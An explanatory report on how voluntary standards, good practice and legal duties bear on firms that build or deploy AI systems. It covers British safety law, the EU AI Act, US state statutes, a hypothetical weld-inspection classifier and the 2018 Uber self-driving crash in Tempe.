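# Voluntary safety standards, good practice and the risk of sanction for those legally responsible for AI systems

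## Legal duties, voluntary standards and sanctions

Safety law places duties on people and organisations whose work can injure others, such as employers, manufacturers, airlines and hospitals. Those who carry these duties are called duty holders. *What is fee for intervention?*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national workplace safety regulator, applies the term to companies, partnerships, public bodies and any self-employed person who puts others at risk. Much of safety law sets the result a duty holder must achieve and leaves the method open. Engineers, trade bodies and regulators publish documents about method, most of which are voluntary, meaning that no statute obliges anyone to follow them. A duty holder who ignores a voluntary document can still be fined, ordered to pay damages or refused a licence. Firms that build or use AI systems are in the same position,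 except that the documents on AI are newer and engineers agree on them less.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a University of York paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, lists DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 14971 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for car electronics. It says that not following such standards "could lead to sanction, even if the standards are not legally required". The paper cites no case at that point, and "could" is vague. We still need to test whether the claim holds, before which courts and regulators, and with what penalties.

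### Rules that name the guard and duties that name the result

Some safety rules, which lawyers call prescriptive, specify equipment in detail. eCFR's *General requirements for all machines* requires American employers to guard the blades of any fan that turns less than seven feet above the floor, with gaps in the guard no wider than half an inch (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its federal regulations). eCFR's *Woodworking machinery requirements* goes further, setting a minimum thickness of 0.037 inch for the mesh around a bandsaw wheel and dictating the wording of a warning label for radial saws. Inspectors can check compliance with little more than a tape measure, and employers can do the same before an inspection, but prescriptive rules cover only the hazards their drafters had in mind.

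Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the main British statute, requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Roughly, the employer must go on reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. British engineers call this test ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The section names no specific technology. In its statement on AI, HSE explains that the Act applies to any technology, including AI, because it sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them.

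Bodies of law mix the two approaches. Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, sorts rules by whether they require an action (means) or an outcome (ends), and by whether they target one contributor to the harm (micro) or the harm itself (macro). The fan guard requirement is a micro-means rule. The same American regulations also contain a micro-ends rule. Where no specific standard exists, a guard can have any design that keeps every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone while the machine runs. Section 2(1), a general duty, is a macro-ends rule. A macro-means rule requires a firm to run a management system for finding and reducing its own risks. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), on the work of a US National Academies committee, describes growing interest in such rules and notes that people sometimes mislabel them "performance-based".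 British law has something close to a macro-means rule alongside its general duty, since it also requires employers to assess their risks.

Britain adopted the general duty after long relying on detailed regulations. By about 1970, according to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations governed safety at work. A new factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft into law, and one took fifteen. Five in six of the accidents that factories reported involved no breach of a specific regulation, which suggests that full compliance would not have prevented most of the injuries. In its 1972 report, Lord Robens's committee complained of "too much law of the wrong type" and proposed a short statement of general duties, with voluntary standards and codes providing most of the detail.

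Even then, the committee wanted inspectors to take approved voluntary standards into account and prosecutors to be able to put them in evidence. Ashton is firm that by "voluntary" Robens did not mean that firms could simply ignore them. Standards have this role because section 2(1) sets out what an employer must achieve without specifying details such as mesh thickness. Employers, inspectors and courts therefore all need an outside measure of what a competent firm does about a given hazard, and a standard that a committee of engineers has already debated is the obvious choice.

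*Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes two objections to this arrangement. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin found the committee's view of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one". Tombs and Whyte argued that the arrangement exposes workers when one of the partners fails to do its part, for instance when budget cuts keep the regulator from enforcing the rules. The second criticism applies to any voluntary standard, because a reluctant firm's incentive to follow one depends on someone checking whether it does.

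### Soft law, good practice and best practice

Soft law is the widest of the terms in use. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, including company principles, codes of conduct, guidance and technical standards. *Soft law 2.0* reports an Arizona State University survey that found 634 AI soft law programmes worldwide up to the end of 2019, only 20 of them from before 2015. Few would have helped an inspector much, since 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were statements of principle, while only 60 were standards and 23 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct. The count is seven years old, and the mix may have changed since. It is still a reason to ask which document someone means when they say that a firm ignored the standards on AI.

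A consensus standard is a technical standard that interested parties have agreed on through a standards body, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) or SAE (which covers vehicles and aircraft). No one is obliged to follow a standard just because one of these bodies has published it.

Good practice is narrower, because it needs recognition from a regulator or a profession. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for its own inspectors, uses the phrase only for standards of risk control that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a duty holder applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE's own codes and guidance are the main written sources. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, trade federations or professional institutions, standards from bodies such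 as ISO and IEC, and even an unwritten practice, if a whole industry follows it and somebody can state it clearly. Before recognising a document, HSE expects it to define its scope and to favour removing hazards over relying on procedures and protective equipment. An ISO standard may therefore be good practice for one machine but irrelevant to another. It may also stop being good practice as technology improves or as people learn more about the hazard.

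HSE normally uses "best practice" to mean risk control above the legal minimum, though in ordinary speech people use the term interchangeably with "good practice". The difference matters when money is short. HSE expects duty holders to apply relevant good practice as a minimum, so a firm that falls below it would have to justify doing so. A firm that meets good practice but declines best practice has ordinarily broken no law, though on high-hazard sites HSE may expect more than the standard contains.

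### Three meanings of "you have to follow it"

Engineers and managers often say that a firm "has to" follow a standard. The phrase runs together three statements with quite different consequences.

Sometimes the law requires compliance with a standard. American machine rules require a guard at the point where the machine does its work to conform with any appropriate standards. Under such a rule, departing from the standard is itself a breach, and an employer will struggle to defend the departure by arguing that its own guard is better designed. British guidance has the same force only where an Act or regulation makes it mandatory, according to a note by the law firm Howes Percival (*Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice*).

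More often the law requires a result, and the standard is the usual way to reach it. HSE (2024) attaches a notice to this effect to its guidance: following it is not compulsory, the reader is free to take other action, and a reader who does follow it will normally be doing enough to comply. Departing is lawful, then, provided the firm gets the result by another route. (An Approved Code of Practice, a British safety code with a special legal status, makes departing riskier, because a defendant who did not follow it must show compliance in some other way.)

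A prosecution from St Helens in north-west England illustrates the mechanism. Duni Poppies Limited ran a machine whose dangerous moving parts any employee could reach while it was operating. The law requires effective measures to prevent access to such parts. According to HSE's guidance, these will normally be fixed or interlocked guards, which HSE called "the expected control in this instance". The company pleaded guilty to breaching regulation 11(1) of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, rather than to departing from the guidance. This is an easy case for the York remark, because the company had neither used the usual guards nor prevented access in another way, and HSE had already taken enforcement action over its machine guarding in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021. A firm that departs from the guidance and can show that its machine is just as safe would be a much better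 test.

In many claims for damages, nobody required the defendant to follow a standard, but the claimant uses the departure from it as evidence. HSE notes, in its research on how courts treat its guidance, that employers owe duties under the common law, which judges have built up case by case, as well as under criminal statutes. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than it should have, and an industry standard gives an expert witness a convenient measure of that care. Ryan and colleagues add that published guidance can be the deciding factor in a liability claim. But the defendant may persuade the court that the standard was out of date or addressed a different kind of system.

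The same standard can have several kinds of legal effect. A standard for machine guards might be compulsory for a factory in Ohio, the usual route to compliance for a factory in Lancashire, and evidence in an injury claim against either. A duty holder therefore learns less from asking whether a standard is "mandatory" than from asking who might use it against them, and in what proceedings.

### What a failing can cost

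A sanction here means any penalty or loss that somebody imposes for a failing. The table lists the main kinds, with figures from British workplace law.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What triggers it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for intervention | HSE, after an inspector's visit | An inspector's written opinion that the duty holder has broken safety law | £188 for each hour of HSE's time |
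| Improvement or prohibition notice | Safety inspector | A breach to put right, or work that risks serious injury | The cost of the changes; lost output while work stops |
| Fine | Criminal court | Conviction for breach of an Act or regulation | Roughly £157,000 per conviction in recent HSE cases |
| Damages | Civil court | Harm from a lack of care or a defective product | Compensation in proportion to the harm, and legal costs |
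| Refused or withdrawn approval | Sector regulator, for example in aviation or medical devices | Failure to show that the system is acceptably safe | No sales, or no operation |
| Professional discipline | Professional body or tribunal | Conduct below the profession's standards | A warning, suspension or loss of the right to practise |

The average fine is a rough calculation. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July meeting, reports 250 prosecutions in twelve months, a conviction rate of 88% and £34.5 million in fines. Dividing the fines by the number of convictions assumes that both come from the same cases, and the average is a poor guide to what any one firm would pay.

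Prosecution is rare. In 2024 to 2025 HSE completed 246 prosecutions and issued over 4,400 notices, about 3,200 of them improvement notices, or some eighteen notices for every prosecution. Like a notice, the fee for intervention needs no court ruling. HSE charges it once an inspector has formed the opinion that the firm is in breach and put it in writing. At the rate that HSE (2026) publishes, twenty hours of staff time cost £3,760. The firm can dispute the invoice, and it pays nothing if the inspector only gives advice. But a firm that departs from guidance can be charged because one inspector believes it has breached its duty.

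### A classifier that checks welds

Suppose a firm that makes steel pipework used to have an employee examine photographs of every weld. It now uses an image classifier, a machine learning model that sorts the photographs into sound and defective welds. If the model classifies a cracked weld as sound, the joint may fail under pressure and injure a worker or someone at the customer's site.

The 1974 Act contains no rule about image classifiers, so the firm faces the general duty. HSE says the law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including controls against cyber attack. It is harder to say which controls would be enough. The firm has established standards for inspecting welds, and those presumably still matter when a model takes over from a person. For the model, HSE says that benchmarks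 are still developing and that it wants to reach a point where AI risk is no longer novel. Ryan and colleagues find limited consensus, and little evidence, about what counts as good practice for safe machine learning, despite the many standards on the subject. They conclude that developers will need other ways to show that they took proper care.

This leaves the pipe firm worse off, in one respect, than the owner of an unguarded machine. The machine owner can look up the guard that an inspector expects and buy it. The pipe firm may find a dozen documents on testing a classifier but no statement from a regulator about which of them suffices, so following one gives it little certainty. Yet if a weld fails, a claimant's lawyer can still ask why the firm never tried the model on photographs from its own workshop, as published guidance advised, and the firm will want to have written down its answer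 beforehand.

The example also assumes that the duty falls on the pipe firm. If a software supplier built the model and trained it on another manufacturer's welds, the pipe firm may not be the only one legally responsible.

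## Working out who holds the duty for an AI system

Several people or firms may be involved in one AI system. Suppose that a pipe manufacturer provided the photographs for the weld classifier, a software company trained the model on them, and an engineering contractor built the model into a camera rig, which the manufacturer then bought. One of the manufacturer's inspectors watches the screen, and a qualified engineer signs the certificate for each joint. If a cracked weld passes inspection, each of them can claim that someone else was responsible.

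Ryan and colleagues offer a method for working out who holds the duty, preferably before an accident happens. A team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the work lists everyone involved in running the system, what they do and what they rely on, including warnings, records and legal duties. The team then works back to the people who developed the system, draws the links between them all and labels each link with a type of responsibility. Finally, it checks the diagram for tasks that nobody holds or that two people hold, and for people who have a task but no means of doing it.

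### Responsible for what, and in which sense

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), by Porter and others in the York group, uses the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Anyone using the formula has to say what the actor did or failed to do, for instance that the software company never tested the model on painted welds. "The supplier is responsible for the classifier" is too vague because it doesn't name a decision, action or omission.

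The word "responsible" in the formula still has four senses, which the York group takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position, including a legal duty of care. Causal responsibility means only that the actor helped cause the occurrence. Legal responsibility means that the actor may have to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment, and moral responsibility means that the actor deserves praise or blame.

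People can be responsible in one sense but not another. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it. A classifier can help cause an accident, but it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so liability and blame must fall on someone else or on nobody. For a duty holder, role responsibility (the duties attached to a role) is the sense to settle first, because a firm can allocate roles in advance.

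### Employers and suppliers under the 1974 Act

The pipe firm's own duties in Britain are fairly clear. Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it owes its employees safe equipment and safe systems of work, with the information, training and supervision they need. Section 3 extends the duty to people the firm does not employ but may put at risk through its business, such as the customer's staff working beside the pipe. The firm must meet both duties so far as is reasonably practicable, and neither section makes an exception for technology it bought from someone else.

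HSE says a central principle is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. That principle is a little awkward to apply to AI, because the software company created much of the risk and the pipe firm cannot see how the model produces its answers.

Under section 6, anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. They must also do the testing this requires, tell the buyer what use they designed or tested the article for, and send new information if a serious risk becomes known. Designers and manufacturers must research their product's risks, and installers must not make it unsafe by how they install it. For the classifier, adequate information would presumably include which steels, weld types and lighting the test photographs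 covered.

Some software may not count as an article for use at work. According to a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, last updated in 2018, the term covers plant for people to use at work and components for such plant, where plant means any machinery, equipment or appliance. A model inside a camera rig seems to be a component. A model that the pipe firm downloads onto an office computer fits the definition less clearly, and its supplier could argue that section 6 does not apply.

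More specific product law may also apply instead of section 6. According to HSE, most new machinery falls under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations. Those regulations place duties on a "responsible person", who is normally the manufacturer but can also be anyone who substantially modifies a machine or who designs and builds one for their own use. A pipe firm that builds its own rig around a bought AI model could therefore have a manufacturer's duties as well as an employer's. HSE's guidance gives no test for whether retraining the model is a substantial modification.

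### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

A firm that sells or uses AI in the European Union also has to work out its role under the EU AI Act, which assigns duties by role. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, defines the two main roles in simple terms: providers develop AI systems and deployers use them. The Act also covers importers and distributors.

The heaviest duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices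 and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for the Act, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. Providers and deployers already have to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems.

The table applies both laws to the weld example. Its British column includes section 7 of the 1974 Act, which requires employees to take reasonable care for anyone their work may affect.

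| Actor | In the weld example | Duty under the British 1974 Act | Role in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Manufacturer that provided the photographs | Probably none for the photographs themselves | None of the four roles above |
| Model developer | Software company | Section 6, if the model counts as an article for use at work | Usually provider |
| Integrator | Contractor that built the rig | Section 6, or the machinery regulations if the rig is a new machine | Provider, if it developed the system it sells |
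| Deploying organisation | Pipe firm | Sections 2 and 3 | Deployer |
| Operator | Inspector at the screen | Section 7 | None, but the employer must support AI literacy |
| Individual professional | Engineer who signs the certificates | Section 7, if the engineer is an employee | As for the operator |

The data supplier's row is nearly empty, although bad photographs could ruin the model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) does include a role for such a firm. It divides the supply chain into developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities, and names the groups primarily responsible for each principle. One organisation can hold several roles.

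A voluntary code is a poor guide to who holds a legal duty. Firms that resell models without developing or deploying them probably fall outside the code, but section 6 covers anyone who supplies an article for use at work. A reseller that checked only the code could wrongly conclude that it has no legal duty.

### What a contract can and cannot transfer

Nothing in sections 2 and 3 lets an employer transfer its duty by contract. The pipe firm can pay the software company to retest the model every month, and the company can promise to reimburse the firm for any damages. But if the monthly tests never happen, an inspector can still ask the pipe firm what it did to make sure they were done. Similarly, under the government's cyber security code, anyone who uses an outside provider should do due diligence on it, and the organisation that deploys a system should test it first, with the developer's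 support.

A contract can create an additional duty holder. Section 4 of the Act concerns people who use premises or equipment provided by someone other than their employer. A contractor who agrees to look after the safety of that equipment is treated as having control of it, to the extent of the agreement, and so takes on a duty. The contract does not necessarily release anyone else from their duty, because the section applies to each person who has control "to any extent".

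Section 6(8) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives suppliers one way to shed part of a duty. It applies where a customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps sufficient to make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The undertaking relieves the supplier of the duty to ensure safe design and construction, but only "to such extent as is reasonable" given its terms. If the pipe firm promised that an inspector would re-examine by hand every weld below a stated confidence score, the software company might be relieved of some of that duty. A standard clause making the customer "responsible for safe use" specifies no steps, so it ought to give the company very little relief. Either way, the company must still tell the customer what it tested the model for.

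Suppliers are generally responsible only for matters within their control, but section 6(8A) stops an importer from using that limit, or a customer's undertaking, to escape responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. A British company that imports an American inspection system may therefore be responsible for design faults it had no chance to see. Under section 6(6), it can still rely on the designer's test results where that is reasonable, instead of repeating the tests.

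### Searching for gaps

Once the team has matched actors to duties, it can look for weaknesses in the arrangement. Ryan and colleagues borrow a technique from industrial safety, in which engineers apply guidewords such as "too much" to a process and ask what would happen. Their guidewords for tasks include "missing", "duplicated", "misassigned", "overloaded" and "late". For the weld classifier, the team might find under "missing" that nobody checks whether new photographs still resemble the training photographs, and under "misassigned" that an inspector has to overrule the model but has no authority to stop production.

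The York team tried this on a system it was developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. Nobody had the task of assuring the software tools used to build the model, so the team proposed adding that task. Many unknown clinic staff had entered the training data over the years, and the team gave the developer the job of checking its quality. But it assigned most of the remedies for wrong or conflicting predictions to the clinician, who was to use professional judgement, talk to the patient and consult an explanation display that might itself be ambiguous.

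The team noticed that although the tool was meant as a second opinion, they had added to the clinician's burden with it. Other risk assessments probably add to people's burden in the same way, because "a human will check" is the easiest remedy to write down.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted for the tests. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

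The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and lost the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left the software detected an emergency, but Uber's design suppressed hard braking for one second, to avoid false alarms, and ruled out emergency braking that could lessen a crash but not prevent it. Avoiding the crash then depended on Vasquez, who looked up about a second before the impact. Phone records show she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

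Uber had removed several safeguards that would have made safety depend less on the operator. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other, a problem it fixed after the crash by changing the frequency of its radars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. Uber also had no safety plan that assigned responsibilities to departments and staff, and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

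Little of this broke a specific rule. Federal guidance on automated vehicles was voluntary, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person on board. Ryan and colleagues say Uber failed to meet established good practice in risk assessment, but they record no known legal duty to follow it. That seems too narrow if "legal duty" includes the ordinary duty to take care, which a negligence claim would have tested. Uber settled with the victim's family, so no court ruled on the point.

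Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against the operator. Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a letter to that office, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

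Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor still ordered the suspension of Uber's permission to test. But the governor acted after a death and well before the investigators reported on the company's practices, so the case gives only weak support to the York remark that ignoring good practice can lead to sanction. The wording of section 3 of the British Act would have raised a more specific question, whether it was reasonably practicable for Uber to keep a second operator in the car, as it had done until the previous autumn.

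### The nearest human and the blame

Ryan and colleagues call an operator in this position a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for the output of a system they did not create and may not understand. The worry is well supported. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. So a human monitor becomes less dependable as the system improves, though the job stays the same. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded in an instant.

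Vasquez is not the cleanest example, however. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to react and prevent the crash. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, at one point for 26.5 seconds without a break, and her training had covered the ban on phones. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. The unfairness lies less in her conviction than in the contrast with Uber, whose poor oversight the NTSB counted among the contributing factors. (The agency does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of damages claims.)

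The York team is arguably too lenient with Uber. It holds the company morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, reasoning that pressure to deliver may have made that failure less than voluntary. Such pressure might excuse an engineer, but it is harder to see how it excuses the company that applied it. The team could not name individual decision makers because the public documents do not, and it concedes that such judgements may be highly subjective.

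Ryan and colleagues recommend countering the liability sink by writing down everyone's tasks early, for instance in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. An engineer who did the work can then prove it, and an operator can point to the person who removed a safeguard. This is sensible, but such records can also help a prosecutor. A line that reads "driver monitors the road" would not have helped Vasquez. The NTSB had published a detailed account of Uber's failings before prosecutors charged her, yet she was the only defendant. Her lawyer raised those failings at sentencing when asking for six months of unsupervised probation, but the request was not granted.

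A role record protects the operator better if it also covers the conditions for doing the task. The pipe firm, for example, would record how many images the inspector sees in an hour, whether the inspector may stop production, and how many cracked welds the inspector catches when a supervisor adds some to the batch as a test. If the inspector misses most of them, the firm should not count the check as a safeguard and needs to give the task to someone or something that can do it.

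## Finding the standards that apply and their legal force

Once the pipe firm knows its duties, it has to work out which documents are relevant to them. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, counts 44 published standards from the main international committee on AI and 48 more in preparation. The European committee has published 18 documents and is drafting another 35. The firm can set most of these aside by asking what legal force each one has and whether it covers the firm, the risk and the date in question.

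### From compulsory standards to custom

The table sorts documents by the consequences a firm faces for ignoring them, with those with the greatest legal force at the top. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

| Kind of document | What a firm faces if it ignores the document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard that a law makes compulsory | A breach of the law itself | Standards for guards under American machine rules |
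| Approved Code of Practice | In a British prosecution, the firm must show that it complied some other way | HSE's code on work equipment |
| Standard with a presumption of conformity | The firm must prove conformity without the presumption | EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers |
| Framework in a statutory defence | Loss of the defence | NIST's generative AI profile, in Texas |
| Regulator's guidance | Questions from an inspector, who will expect an equally safe alternative | HSE's guidance on machine guarding |
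| Consensus standard | Evidence against the firm in a claim or prosecution | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Custom | Weaker evidence, because someone must first prove that the custom exists | A second inspector's check of every critical weld |

Among American states, Montana probably comes closest to making an AI standard compulsory. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies where an AI system controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part. The deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. This is a duty rather than a defence, but a mild one, since a firm can consider a standard and then reject it. The statute gives the ISO/IEC standard's number as 4200, presumably meaning 42001. It also calls for the policy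 "after deploying the system", which is late to start considering risk.

The Montana rule refers to the latest version of NIST's framework, so firms there have to watch for revisions, because NIST can change what they must consider without a vote in the legislature. When American federal agencies write a standard into a regulation, they must adopt one edition, and later revisions have no effect until the agency amends the rule. That is why some federal safety rules still refer to editions from the 1960s and 1970s, and firms under a federal rule may have to follow an obsolete standard.

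Wording can mislead lower down the table. The word "shall" appears throughout the UK government's cyber security code for AI. In a statute it would signal an obligation, but the government defines it here as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A firm that ignores a "shall" provision has therefore failed to follow the code but has not necessarily broken any law.

### The presumption of conformity in the EU

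The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies for the detail on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a system conforms to one of these standards, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers.

A published standard creates the presumption only once a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the standard against the Act and, if the standard passes, publishes the reference.

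CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the two main European standards bodies at the end of July, called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. A provider that adopted it in August was therefore following a sensible standard that did not yet have any special legal status.

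EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet that requirement, but not the requirements for the system's accuracy, which are in other articles.

So far EN 18286 appears to be the only standard with this status under the Act. By comparison, *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) counted 529 entries on the list of harmonised standards for machinery. Other AI standards are still in draft. The one on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cyber security, is expected to be published in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, at the end of May 2027.

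These dates have slipped before. The original deadline was April 2025 and the next was August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, and its recitals give the late standards as one reason. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, providers will have the presumption of conformity about three months before they need it.

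A provider may ignore a harmonised standard and prove conformity with its own evidence, but this usually means more work and less certainty. Under Article 43, providers of some biometric systems may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

The rules for the pipe firm's camera rig are more complicated because the EU has now moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law. Until there are AI standards under that law, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards where these cover the same requirements. Following the Act's codes of practice, including the one for general-purpose models, gives no presumption of conformity.

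### Statutory defences in American states

A statutory defence gives a firm a reason to follow a framework without requiring it to. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* includes one, but accounts of it differ. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a defence for any developer or deployer that complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a law firm's summary, describes a narrower defence for someone who discovers a violation through feedback, testing, state guidelines or compliance with a framework. The summary also specifies NIST's profile for generative AI.

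The narrower account looks more reliable because it places the framework among the other routes. On that reading, a company cannot claim immunity just by adopting the framework. It must also have discovered the violation. The defence applies only to the state's action under the Act, so it would not stop an injured worker from suing for negligence.

A defence of this kind can also be repealed. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to align their risk management with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent, and gave those who complied a defence against the state's attorney general. The Act never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start. A state working group had already proposed removing the references to outside standards. The new law drops the risk management programmes and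 focuses on telling consumers about automated decisions, so a company that paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to secure the old defence can no longer use it for that purpose. Compliance with the new law is no defence under other laws. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

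Legislators elsewhere have continued to propose such rules. A Washington bill would presume that firms following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 comply with the statute. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield developers from product liability claims if they tested their systems in line with industry best practice and sent the attorney general a data sheet that included the results of their own testers' attacks on the system. Fryc points out that most of these bills do not specify who decides whether a framework is good enough. A New York bill would give that power to the attorney general. Without such a rule, a firm that picks an obscure framework may learn only in court whether that framework qualifies.

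### Contracts, procurement and insurance

Private parties can make any document binding between themselves, wherever it stands in the table. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) observe in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that contracts, insurance and procurement can make a voluntary standard mandatory in effect. Suppose an oil company buys the firm's pipes under a contract that requires the firm to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the certificate lapses, the firm is in breach even if every weld is sound. Depending on the terms, the oil company may be entitled to damages or to end the contract without a regulator's involvement.

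Public buyers in the EU have less freedom. When they name a standard in a tender, procurement law generally requires them to add the words "or equivalent", so a bidder can try to prove that another method meets the same requirements.

An insurer can require a firm to follow a testing standard as a condition of cover. Under the British Insurance Act 2015, the insurer generally cannot refuse a claim because the firm failed to follow the standard if the firm shows that the failure could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Failing to keep training records would probably not matter if faulty wiring burned down the factory, but it might matter a great deal if an untrained inspector passed a cracked weld. Businesses can agree to give up this protection, so the pipe firm should read its policy as well as the Act.

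### The German scale

Some laws refer to a level of technical knowledge instead of naming a document. German law has a scale of three levels, which Becker and colleagues trace to a 1978 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

The least demanding level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, an authority or court only has to find out what most practitioners accept, and a published standard is good evidence of that. The "state of the art" is stricter because it follows the front of technical development, so it can include methods that most practitioners have not yet adopted. The strictest level is the "state of science and technology", where the latest scientific knowledge determines the precautions required. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence.

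If most pipe makers tested a weld classifier once, before installing it, that would be the accepted rule. If a few leading firms had shown that retesting after every change of camera catches more errors, retesting would probably belong to the state of the art. If researchers then found that such classifiers miss a certain type of crack in polished steel, the finding would immediately count towards the state of science and technology, long before a committee could put it into a standard.

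A firm that relies on a published standard is therefore safest where the law requires it to follow the accepted rules and most exposed where the law requires it to meet the state of science and technology. This strictest level also applies outside the regulation of reactors. Under the German Product Liability Act, a producer can escape liability if the state of science and technology could not have revealed the defect when the product went on the market. Showing that no standard mentioned the defect would not be enough. The term "state of the art" can also mislead English speakers, because in everyday English it often means the most advanced method that exists.

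### Whether a document covers the case

A document high on the list may still be irrelevant to the case. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions and found that much depends on whether a standard applies to the defendant and the risk at issue, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time.

HSE's criteria for recognising good practice help with this test. HSE wants the practice to be clearly stated, to have a defined scope and to favour removing hazards or controlling them physically at the source. It also wants the practice to take account, where relevant, of the risk to individuals and society, the costs and benefits, and how feasible and effective the controls are.

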